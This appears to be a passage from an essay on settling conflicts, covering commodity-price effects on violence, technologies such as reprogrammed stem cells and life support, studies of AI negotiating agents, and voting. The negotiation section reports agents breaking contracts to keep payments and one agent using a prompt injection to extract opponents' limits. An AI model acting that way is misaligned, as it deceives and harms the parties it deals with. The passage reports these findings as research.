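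Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, and Dube and Vargas found that the slump increased violence more in municipalities that grew more coffee. Oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005. In the 2009 draft of their paper, they estimate that paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent in the average municipality that transported oil.

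New wealth has two opposite effects on violence. Better wages discourage fighting because recruits have to give up better-paid work, which economists call the *opportunity-cost effect*. But wealth that someone can seize encourages fighting because there is more to win, which they call the *rapacity effect*. Suppose a labourer earns 100 a month picking coffee and could get 80 from an armed group. If the coffee price collapses and the wage falls to 60, joining the group pays better. It also pays better if the wage stays at 100 but an oil boom raises the group's offer to 130.

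A high coffee price also makes the harvest more tempting to steal. But coffee takes many workers to grow, so much of the gain goes into wages. Oil production takes expensive equipment and few workers, so a boom does little to raise labourers' wages but greatly increases what people can gain by stealing the oil or the tax revenue from it.

Dube and Vargas found evidence of both effects. When coffee prices fell, so did wages in coffee areas, while the oil boom raised local government revenue in oil areas. Armed groups were well placed to take some of this money. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets, and thieves drilled many holes in the main pipeline to steal oil.

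Other explanations fit less well. Satellite images show no extra planting of coca, the raw material for cocaine, in coffee areas, so the violence there probably didn't come from farmers switching to coca and bringing in the drug trade. Dube and Vargas also found the same pattern for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco as for coffee, and for coal and gold as for oil, so the oil industry's political prominence is unlikely to explain the contrast.

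### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

In *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided Africa into half-degree squares, about 55 kilometres across at the equator. They combined the locations of mines for 14 minerals with records of conflict from 1997 to 2010, and found that higher world mineral prices led to more fighting around the mines. They estimate that the long rise in prices might explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period.

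Gantier (2020) compared minerals with crops in sub-Saharan Africa, using squares of land of the same size over the same years. The average likelihood of conflict was about 6.3 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in mineral prices increased it by 0.91 percentage points, and a 10 per cent rise in crop prices reduced it by about 0.16 percentage points.

The broadest check is *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021), which combined 46 natural experiments. Across all commodities, price changes had no average effect on conflict because opposing effects cancelled out. The table gives the separate estimates from a 2020 draft by Blair and colleagues. Each figure is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation.

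| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average for these studies | Average if true effects differ between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals mined by hand | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |

These small numbers can mean large effects because prices can change so much. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

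The average effect for farm products is clear across existing studies, but the effect varies so much that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a new place. Some of this variation supports the theory. For example, Blair and colleagues cite research in which higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small, more labour-intensive farms did. Presumably, less of the money from plantations reached people who might join the fighting.

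Minerals that people dig by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, are a harder test because they create many jobs but are easy to steal. Theft seems to matter slightly more than the jobs. The four estimates for commercial mines are too few to show much, so the combined evidence on minerals is more mixed than Berman and colleagues' result alone suggests.

One prominent study found that farm prices made no difference to the start of full civil wars, which have at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, attributes this result to the study's price index, which weighted each crop by its recent share of a country's exports. If growing unrest disrupts the coffee harvest, coffee's share falls, and the index changes even if world prices do not. Ciccone reanalysed the same data, on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007, with fixed weights.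 In that analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in farm prices reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent.

Ciccone also cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was onshore but reduced it where it was offshore. Rebels can reach a pipeline on land more easily than a platform at sea. A government with offshore oil can therefore spend the extra money on soldiers or public services without giving its opponents much more to seize.

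So new wealth helps keep the peace when possible fighters earn it as wages, and endangers the peace when an armed group can seize it. A donor who wanted to calm Elm Street and Mill Road would do better to employ members of both congregations than to leave a chest of gold in their shared hall. The congregations could agree to divide the gold, but like Fearon's gunslingers, they might not trust each other to keep the agreement.

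These studies compare places with each other over short periods, so they can't show what decades of growth do to a whole country. They also measure fighting rather than disagreement. Colombia's guerrillas said they were fighting for the rural poor and for land redistribution. A better coffee harvest gave potential recruits a better alternative to fighting, but it didn't settle whether the guerrillas were right. Wealth can therefore make a value conflict less violent without bringing the two sides' values any closer.

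### Inventions that let people keep two promises

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) argue in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* that technology can sometimes resolve the moral disagreement itself, by letting people meet obligations that used to clash.

The term *moral overload* comes from the economist Timur Kuran. A person is morally overloaded when no feasible option meets the minimum standards set by all their values, so they will fail in some duty whatever they do. Suppose a town wants to score at least 6 out of 10 for both security and privacy. Cameras on every street give it 8 for security and 3 for privacy, and having no cameras gives it 3 and 9. Putting cameras on half the streets gives it 5 and 6, which is still too low for security. Then someone invents a camera that hides people's identities unless a court orders otherwise, and the town gets 7 for both.

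Even a justified choice between two duties leaves what philosophers call *moral residue*, guilt or regret about the unmet duty. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that we have a further duty to arrange our lives so that we can do everything we ought to do. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that moral residue often motivates invention. Their examples include the baby monitor, which lets parents visit the neighbours while looking after a child, and environmental technology in Germany, which they trace to a political demand for both growth and clean air.

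A new option can never make moral overload worse if the standards stay fixed, because all the old options remain. Yet van den Hoven and colleagues admit that inventions can create new dilemmas. One of their examples is prenatal diagnosis, which may force parents to choose between continuing a pregnancy and preventing a life of suffering. Parents can still decline the test, but the moral meaning of the old outcome has changed, because an illness that used to be bad luck may now look like the result of their decision.

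Inventions may also address the wrong problem. Van den Hoven and colleagues note that better crops may do little about hunger if its main cause is the distribution of food, land and income. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that some dilemmas result from earlier bad decisions. A government that had cut its healthcare budget was more likely to face such dilemmas when the pandemic came, and might have needed more hospital beds before it needed new technology.

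The theory has a larger gap when applied to value conflicts, because it describes one person, or one society, with several values. Elm Street and Mill Road don't share a list of standards. If Elm Street's minimum is that nobody preaches heresy in the town, and Mill Road's is that it can preach its doctrine every Sunday, no machine will satisfy both. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* usefully distinguishes conflicts that exist only because of technical limits, which engineering can help to resolve, from those where the values themselves are incompatible, which it can't. It is often hard to tell which kind a conflict is until the technology arrives.

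### Stem cells without embryos

The dispute over embryo research was a conflict of both kinds. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin grew the first lines of human embryonic stem cells. These cells are *pluripotent*, meaning they can become any type of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to study diseases and replace damaged tissue, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos about five days old. Some people regarded this as killing, while others thought it wrong to hold back possible cures for the sake of a cluster of cells too small to see clearly without a microscope.

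In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Congress passed bills to relax this restriction in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both.

Meanwhile, some people looked for a way round the problem. In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, reviewed four ideas for obtaining pluripotent cells without destroying a living embryo:

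- taking cells from embryos that had already died
- removing a single cell from an embryo without harming it
- engineering an embryo-like object that could not develop
- turning ordinary body cells back into something like embryonic ones.

The fourth raised the fewest moral objections, but nobody yet knew how to do it.

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University started with 24 candidate genes and found that adding just four of them could turn a mouse skin cell into an *induced pluripotent stem cell*. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and Thomson's separately reported doing the same with human cells. Yamanaka told the *New York Times* that he had once looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's clinic, thought of his own daughters, and decided there must be another way. This is the motive van den Hoven and colleagues describe.

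The discovery gave both sides something they wanted. Bush welcomed it in his January 2008 State of the Union address as a way past the old divisions. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, dropped his plans to clone human embryos and turned to the new method. Reprogramming also needed no human eggs, so it avoided a separate dispute about the risks to women who donated them. Nobody had to trade away a sacred value, because opponents of embryo research could support the new cells without conceding anything about embryos.

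### What the new cells left unsettled

The new cells could not immediately replace embryonic cells. One of Yamanaka's four genes can cause cancer, and about a fifth of the mice bred from an early version of the cells developed tumours. Researchers also needed embryonic cells to check whether the new ones behaved the same way.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from the discovery. Supporters of the funding restriction saw it as proof that science could advance without destroying embryos. Thomson and Alan Leshner, the head of a large American scientific society, replied in the *Washington Post* that the discovery had depended on earlier work with embryonic cells and that the restriction had probably delayed it.

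In 2009 President Barack Obama lifted Bush's restriction. Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells then sued, arguing that the new policy broke a law against federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed. To show that the policy harmed them personally, they said it would increase competition for their grants, so a dispute about the value of embryos reached the courts through a claim about grant money. A judge briefly halted the funding in 2010, but the government won on appeal, and the case ended in 2013 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

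Some research also needs embryos because embryos are its subject. Reprogrammed skin cells could not show why so many pregnancies fail in the first weeks, and they did not affect what fertility clinics did with their spare embryos.

Reprogrammed cells also complicated the moral argument. In 2009 researchers in China bred live mice whose bodies came entirely from such cells, by putting them into modified mouse embryos that could supply the placenta but not the body. If an embryo matters because it could become a person, one might ask why a skin cell doesn't matter too. Defenders of the embryo reply that it develops by itself in a womb, whereas a skin cell has to be turned into something else first. This is a reasonable distinction, but nobody needed it before skin cells could be reprogrammed.

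### Embryos made from skin

The next dispute concerned how long researchers could let an embryo grow. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit of 14 days, and Britain and several other countries wrote it into law. For three decades this compromise was easy to follow because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Once the rule began to prevent experiments, scientists pressed for a change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion.

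Researchers had also begun to make *embryo models*, clusters of stem cells that organise themselves much like an early embryo. In 2021 a team led by Jose Polo in Australia made one from reprogrammed skin cells. Reprogramming had offered a way to do stem-cell research without embryos, but it could now produce something resembling one. Australia's regulator decided that the country's law on embryos covered these models. British law did not cover them, so in 2024 researchers and ethicists there published a voluntary code instead.

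By 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had grown models that resembled an embryo at 14 days. An ordinary embryo comes from an egg and a sperm, has a certain structure, and may become a baby. These features had always gone together, but a model can have much of the structure without coming from an egg and a sperm, and nobody knows how much potential it has to become a baby. People who agreed about embryos may therefore disagree about models if they cared about different features.

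More evidence could help people who care about an embryo model's potential to develop, but the decisive experiment would be to transfer a human embryo model into a womb, which almost everyone wants to forbid. The nearest evidence comes from a 2023 study in which researchers in China transferred monkey embryo models into eight female monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted.

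Even so, the new cells benefited both sides, because they let scientists do a great deal of research without destroying embryos. They resolved the part of the conflict that came from a technical limit, but people still disagreed about what an embryo is worth, and later inventions led to new disputes over that question.

### Ventilators and the definition of death

Life-support technology created a dispute that had hardly existed before, about when a person is dead. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped. These events came so close together that people rarely had to decide which one was death. The ventilators that spread through hospitals in the 1950s could keep a patient's heart beating long after the brain had stopped working.

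The first human heart transplant, in December 1967, made it urgent to decide whether a patient with a beating heart could already be dead. Doctors could use a dead patient's heart to save someone else, but removing it would be killing if the patient was still alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating a permanently non-functioning brain as a criterion of death. Its reasons were that keeping such patients on machines was a burden on families and hospitals, and that out-of-date criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant.

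The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the usefulness of a definition was no evidence that it was true. Defenders of the new criterion gave a better argument, that without the brain to coordinate it, the body is only a collection of organs and no longer a living whole. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this by describing bodies that had survived for months or years after a diagnosis of brain death, one of them for more than 14 years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections. Defenders can answer that the permanent loss of consciousness is what matters, but then they need to explain why a patient who breathes without help and will never wake up is not dead too.

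American states adopted the new criterion alongside the old one, but New Jersey exempted people whose religion rejects the new one. In December 2013 a hospital in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from surgery. Her family believed she was alive and moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018.

New Jersey's exemption is itself a new option, and a fairly successful one, because it lets people who disagree about death each follow their own definition. But nurses and doctors may have to treat someone they regard as dead, and an intensive-care bed that one patient occupies for years is unavailable to others. The wider disagreement has not faded either. In 2023 a commission that drafts model laws for the American states suspended its attempt to revise the definition of death because its members could not agree.

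Further inventions might remove some of the pressure on the definition of death. If surgeons could rely on pig organs, for instance, nobody would need a definition that allows them to take beating hearts from people. This would help the way reprogrammed cells helped with embryos, though people who object to using animals would have a new complaint. Families and doctors would still have to decide when to turn off the ventilator, a decision that nobody faced before ventilators existed and that they can't avoid by leaving the machine on.

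### How far to trust the cases

Inventions can end moral disputes, as reprogrammed cells did, or start them, as ventilators did, but two cases picked with hindsight can't show how often each happens. The price studies avoid this problem because they follow all the municipalities or squares in their data, including the ones where nothing happened. A comparable study of technology would have to start from a list of disputes and proposed solutions drawn up before the results were known.

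The Council's 2005 review is a very small example of such a list. Of its four ideas, only reprogramming came into wide use. But even this list is biased towards success, because it includes only ideas that already looked promising, and the dispute they addressed had attracted a lot of money and talent.

A dispute may also fade for reasons that have little to do with the invention. In Gallup's annual polls, the share of Americans who considered embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable rose from 52 per cent in 2002 to 64 per cent in May 2007. Researchers first announced reprogrammed human cells six months later, so the dispute may have faded partly because opinion had already changed.

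New technology sometimes changes people's moral views. Van den Hoven and colleagues give the example of contraceptives, which changed sexual morality as well as what people could do. They think technology rarely changes fundamental values, so we can usually judge progress by the values we hold now. That is less reassuring in a dispute between two sides, because the values we hold now may be those of the side that won. Many people today see reliable contraception as having resolved a conflict between sexual freedom and responsibility for children, but someone in 1950 who believed that sex belonged only in marriage would have said it helped the other side win.

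## Tests of AI negotiating agents: gains found, gains missed and who gets them

Reprogrammed cells gave people a new option, while bargaining software could help them find good deals among the options they already have. Human negotiators lose track of long agendas, as the tenants who faced an AI landlord did, and Forethought hopes that AI systems will one day search for good deals on negotiators' behalf.

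An *AI negotiating agent* is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or firm. Most new ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, so they can discuss any term that can be put into words. To test them, researchers usually give each agent secret payoffs, let the agents talk, and compare the result with the best deals available. Companies have since released stronger models than those tested, so some of the failures found in these tests may now be smaller.

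### Agreement comes easily

Two agents bargaining with each other nearly always reach a deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts and reached a deal in 159 of 162 attempts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers of goods for resale. Copies of the same model reached a deal with each other 98.9 per cent of the time. But some deal was better for both sides than none, as in most laboratory bargaining tasks for people, so an agent could reach agreement without bargaining well.

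*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a setting where agreement is harder to reach. Five parties negotiate over a project, a deal needs four votes, and one party secretly wants the talks to fail. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached agreement in only 47 per cent of games, but it never accepted less than it could get by walking away. GPT-5.4-Mini, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, reached agreement in 99.5 per cent, but in about two thirds of those games somebody accepted a deal worse for them than no deal. A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that an agent has trouble refusing.

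An agent's manner also affects how often it gets a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent then faced every other in over 120,000 negotiations about buying a chair, renting a home and taking a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, so in the two scenarios with several issues they created more total value and earned more for themselves.

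Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmth made no significant difference to the deal's total value, and the warm agent got less of it. Warmth seems to have prevented breakdowns rather than helped agents find better trades. Participants wrote their own instructions, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

### Good trades go unmade

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks about phones, meals, taxi rides and flats. Each agent has secret values for the price and for other terms, such as the speed of delivery or the length of a lease. The price only transfers money between the two sides, so the joint gain depends on the other terms. Suppose a tenant would pay 40 a month to have the utility bills included, which would cost the landlord 25. Including them adds 15 to the joint gain, and any rent increase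 between 25 and 40 leaves both better off.

The agents missed many such trades. No model ran out of time in more than 8.2 per cent of tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's agreements realised on average only 67 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, and InternVL3-38B's only 57 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier, or came within about 5 per cent of it, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, the highest share of any model. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5 per cent.

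Many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided. Liu and colleagues also checked whether agreements were fair, using a standard that allows a split as uneven as 72 to 28 on the frontier. Even by that standard, only 8.5 per cent of Claude's agreements and 8.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair.

Adding buyers and sellers widens the option space, because each agent may find a better-matched partner. Yet the average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets, on a scale where 100 is an immediate, efficient and equal deal. Part of this fall may be due to stricter scoring, since each deal in a larger market is compared with the best one open to any pair. But the drop varied widely between models, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 11.5 for InternVL3-38B.

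Agents may even miss an outcome they both want. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues between two unnamed families of models. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, but the agents failed to choose it in 76.6 per cent of their deals. Only 0.7 per cent of the deals were on the frontier. Choosing at random from the deals acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures. The agents did slightly better on total value, losing 20.5 per cent of what was available, compared with 24.1 per cent for random deals.

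One reason is that models tend to project their own priorities onto others. Li and colleagues showed the same transcripts to a model that had payoffs of its own. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6 per cent of the time when they were reversed. This mistake is a serious obstacle to logrolling, because an agent that treats both sides as having the same top priority has no reason to look for a swap.

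Telling agents what the other side wants does not fix the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Their reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The final deal depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what the agents valued.

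Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Agents might reach more efficient deals through a neutral mediator that both sides trust with their secrets, as *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) proposes.

### What stronger models add

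In Liang and Xu's experiment, a buyer and seller negotiate only a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells in shops for 60. The quantity determines the joint profit, and the payment divides it. If the buyer could sell 80 units but orders 60, the two sides lose about 20 × 30 = 600 in joint profit.

| Models | Share of possible joint gain | Deals that lose money for a party |
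|---|---|---|
| Strongest: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Stronger models created more value and avoided disastrous deals. Liang and Xu had told every agent to refuse loss-making deals, but some agents still made them. Nearly all of these deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models tested that do not reason step by step before answering.

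Capability accounted for about two thirds of the variation in joint gains that the researchers could explain. But all the factors they varied explained only 7 per cent of the variation among deals in which nobody lost money. The strongest models also took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for every round it took, all three groups of models achieved between 65 and 68 per cent of the possible gain. A round takes only seconds, so this penalty matters mainly to firms whose staff have to review each offer.

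These agents came much closer to the maximum than those in AgenticPay, probably because they had less to discover. Their instructions included the formulas for both sides' profits, and they didn't have to negotiate trades across a long list of terms with hidden priorities.

### Clauses for bad weeks

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can agree on prices and quantities, and can also add *contingent clauses*, which specify what each party must do if something goes wrong. Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim to measure how much value such clauses could add and whether agents use them. ContractSim is therefore an unusually direct test of a wider option space.

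A customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer for several weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices jump around, part of each delivery to the caterer goes missing, and unused stock spoils. Only the caterer knows how likely these problems are. Sajja and colleagues compared the agents' contracts with three frontiers:

- **No clauses:** the best contracts without contingent clauses that the parties could keep at least 95 per cent of the time, if both were honest about everything they knew.
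- **With clauses:** the best contracts under the same conditions, but with contingent clauses allowed.
- **Simple haggling:** the best contracts that a basic program reached without revealing its secrets. It makes an ambitious demand, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets its current demand.

Clauses can push the frontier outward, as an invented example shows. Suppose a caterer can make ten pizzas a week, except in one week out of five, when it can make only six. Each pizza creates a joint gain of 4. Without clauses, the caterer can safely promise only six pizzas, for a gain of 24 a week. With a clause that lets it deliver six in a bad week for a lower payment, it can promise ten. It then delivers an average of 9.2 pizzas a week, for an average gain of 36.8.

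When nothing could go wrong, the agents' contracts were fairly efficient, and some were on the frontier. The agents did much worse under uncertainty. In one very uncertain environment with thin margins, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that left both sides better off than no deal. A tomato there costs $2.50 on average, and about a quarter of each order goes missing, so each tomato that arrives costs roughly $3.33. The customer values a bowl of soup, which takes one tomato, at only $3, so the gains had to come from pizza and pasta.

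Yet the haggling program found contracts that helped both sides even in this environment, so a negotiator could reach such deals without giving away secrets. Each pairing of models negotiated only three times per environment, so the exact count of three out of nine is uncertain, but the agents did worse than the program in easier environments too.

The agents did not add contingent clauses unless Sajja and colleagues prompted them to. The experiment does not establish why, but the set-up suggests two reasons. First, a caterer that proposes a clause about missed deliveries reveals that deliveries may fail, which could scare off the customer. Second, clauses were optional, unlike prices and quantities, and an agent can work out a clause's value only by considering many possible weeks in which things go wrong.

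Prompting produced more clauses, but it hardly made the contracts easier to keep. A clause helps only if it fits the risk it is meant to cover. Letting the caterer replace pizza with pasta, for example, is little use when the missing ingredient is basil, which goes into both.

### Breaking the contract

Sajja and colleagues also tested whether agents keep to contracts. They gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that complied as long as the model did. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically waiting until all the food had arrived and then withholding the last payment. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest when it played the caterer.

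Bad luck explains little of this. A caterer program designed to comply broke its contract in only 2.8 per cent of games, and the models did not behave noticeably better when contracts were easier to keep or had more contingent clauses.

The agents were told to maximise their own payoff, and nobody punished a breach, so by cheating they were arguably following instructions. When Sajja and colleagues forbade breach or told agents that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The agents' own payoffs also fell, and when both measures applied, caterers earned much less than the compliant program did. A firm that cares only about its profit might therefore leave out the prohibition. If every firm does so, they face the same problem as the congregations with loudspeakers, and nobody can rely on the contracts that would make them all better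 off.

### Who gets the gains

In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, agents with more dominant instructions earned more from each deal they reached, but those deals created less value for both sides combined. More dominant instructions did not make agreement more likely.

The agent that claimed the most value used a *prompt injection*, a message with hidden commands that trick another model into disobeying its instructions. The agent used this to make its opponents reveal what they would accept, then pressed them for better terms. Other agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with. The agent with the best overall record prepared carefully before each negotiation and guarded its notes. It ranked near the top for creating value, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied, so an agent can do well at all three.

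Liang and Xu found that patience had the largest effect on how the agents split the joint gain. They told both agents how much each would lose from delay. Buyers got 71 per cent of the gain when they were patient and sellers were in a hurry, but only 40 per cent when it was the other way round. A firm can write any degree of patience into its agent's instructions, whatever its real deadlines. If both sides exaggerate their patience, neither gains an advantage and the talks take longer.

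Among models from the same company, the more capable one got a larger share of the gain. GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini, both as buyer and as seller. Capability was a poor predictor of share when comparing models from different companies. Qwen3-Max was among the strongest models, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

A general-purpose model may also negotiate against a program built for negotiating. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely downloadable language models on haggling over freight prices. The models lost to the two strongest specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. They were much weaker than the best commercial models, and one failed mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer.

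People outside the deal may lose as well. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), AI agents negotiate tariffs and market access for six imaginary countries. If a country promises one supplier 30 per cent of its market, the others have to share the remaining 70. A deal that suits both signatories can therefore harm a third country.

### Sixty-nine people and a broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an online market, without a human approving each deal. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

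Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, with an even chance of each. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

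On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought them for $2.45 less, substantial differences in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The extra deals may have created value, but the better prices only moved money from one colleague to another.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. They had seen their results from all four markets before choosing, so they could have compared prices. Perhaps they cared more about getting rid of an item, such as a bicycle, than about a few dollars.

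In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers having asked for more to begin with. This seems to conflict with the results on dominance and patience, but Vaccaro and colleagues had far more negotiations in which to detect an effect, and Liang and Xu changed a number in the payoffs rather than the agent's tone.

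### When a better agent makes the other side poorer

A stronger agent can raise the joint gain and still leave the other party with less. In an invented example, Elm Street and Mill Road both use basic agents, which find a joint gain of 80 and split it equally. Elm Street then pays 10 for a better agent, which finds a gain of 90 but secures 60 per cent of it for Elm Street, so Mill Road's share falls from 40 to 36. If Mill Road buys a better agent too, the gain rises to 95 and they split it equally again.

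| Agents | Joint gain | Payoffs before fees (Elm Street, Mill Road) | Payoffs after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both basic | 80 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |
| Elm Street has the better agent | 90 | (54, 36) | (44, 36) |
| Both have the better agent | 95 | (47.5, 47.5) | (37.5, 37.5) |

When only Elm Street upgrades, Mill Road loses 4 even though the joint gain rises by 10. Its share falls from a half to two fifths, so the joint gain would have to rise by more than a quarter for Mill Road to benefit. As with the renovated building, refusing the deal would not help Mill Road.

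Liang and Xu's experiment had a similar result. The buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 41.9 per cent when GPT-5-mini played both sides to 35.2 per cent when GPT-5.2 took over as the seller. For the buyer to do as well as before, the joint gain would have had to rise by 19 per cent, which was impossible because these OpenAI models were already realising about 96 per cent of the maximum when each bargained with a copy of itself. AgenticPay's agents left at least a third of the gain unclaimed, so a better agent there would have more room to help both sides.

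The fees also create a prisoner's dilemma. Each congregation does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, but when both upgrade, each gets 37.5 instead of 40. Bargaining skill is then partly a positional good, and the contest resembles the one over towers. If the fee were below 7.5, each would get more than 40 when both upgrade.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents. One is to give everyone access to a decent basic agent, and the other is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second would protect Mill Road from Elm Street's better agent, but people with weak agents would have fewer partners and miss the larger gains that a strong agent can find. The paper also points out that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

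Markets may not correct the problem by themselves. If the participants in Project Deal are typical, people with weak agents will not complain or switch, because they won't know they are getting worse deals.

### Pizza and principles

Nearly all these tests concern money. Sarker and colleagues include local communities and advocacy groups among their parties, but they represent each party's concerns as a list of scores, and an agent accepts any total above its threshold. Like the business students who negotiated over a sacred forest, these agents start by assuming that enough of one thing makes up for the loss of another.

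An agent bargaining for Elm Street on these terms might give up a hymn in exchange for use of the kitchen and report a success. The congregation might then refuse to honour the deal. Or the agent might offer Mill Road money to drop its objection to the hymn, and make the dispute worse before anyone at Elm Street knew about the offer.

The agent would first have to learn which issues its congregation is willing to trade. Anthropic's interviews with its employees each took less than ten minutes, and one agent later bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

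## Combining many people's preferences with the help of AI

An agent that bargains for Elm Street has to learn what one congregation wants. A decision for the whole town, such as how early anyone may ring bells, involves the preferences of thousands of people, most of whom will never negotiate with each other. They need *preference aggregation*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. The most familiar is voting, which can work well with a few options and badly with many.

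### How extra options can leave a vote without a winner

Suppose three congregations vote on when bells may first ring on Sundays. Elm Street wants 8 o'clock, Mill Road wants 9 and Station Road wants 11, and each prefers times closer to its own favourite. Mill Road and Station Road would vote for 9 over any earlier time, and Elm Street and Mill Road would vote for 9 over any later time, so 9 beats every alternative. When the options lie on a single line like this, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

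Now suppose the town gives the three congregations 100 to divide by majority vote, and each wants as much as it can get. They consider an even split between Elm Street and Mill Road, (50, 50, 0). Elm Street and Station Road both prefer (60, 0, 40). But Mill Road and Station Road prefer (0, 45, 55) to that, and Elm Street and Mill Road prefer (50, 50, 0) to (0, 45, 55), which brings them back to the first split. The gift makes the congregations richer, but a majority will always prefer some other way of dividing it, because two of them can do better by taking from the third.

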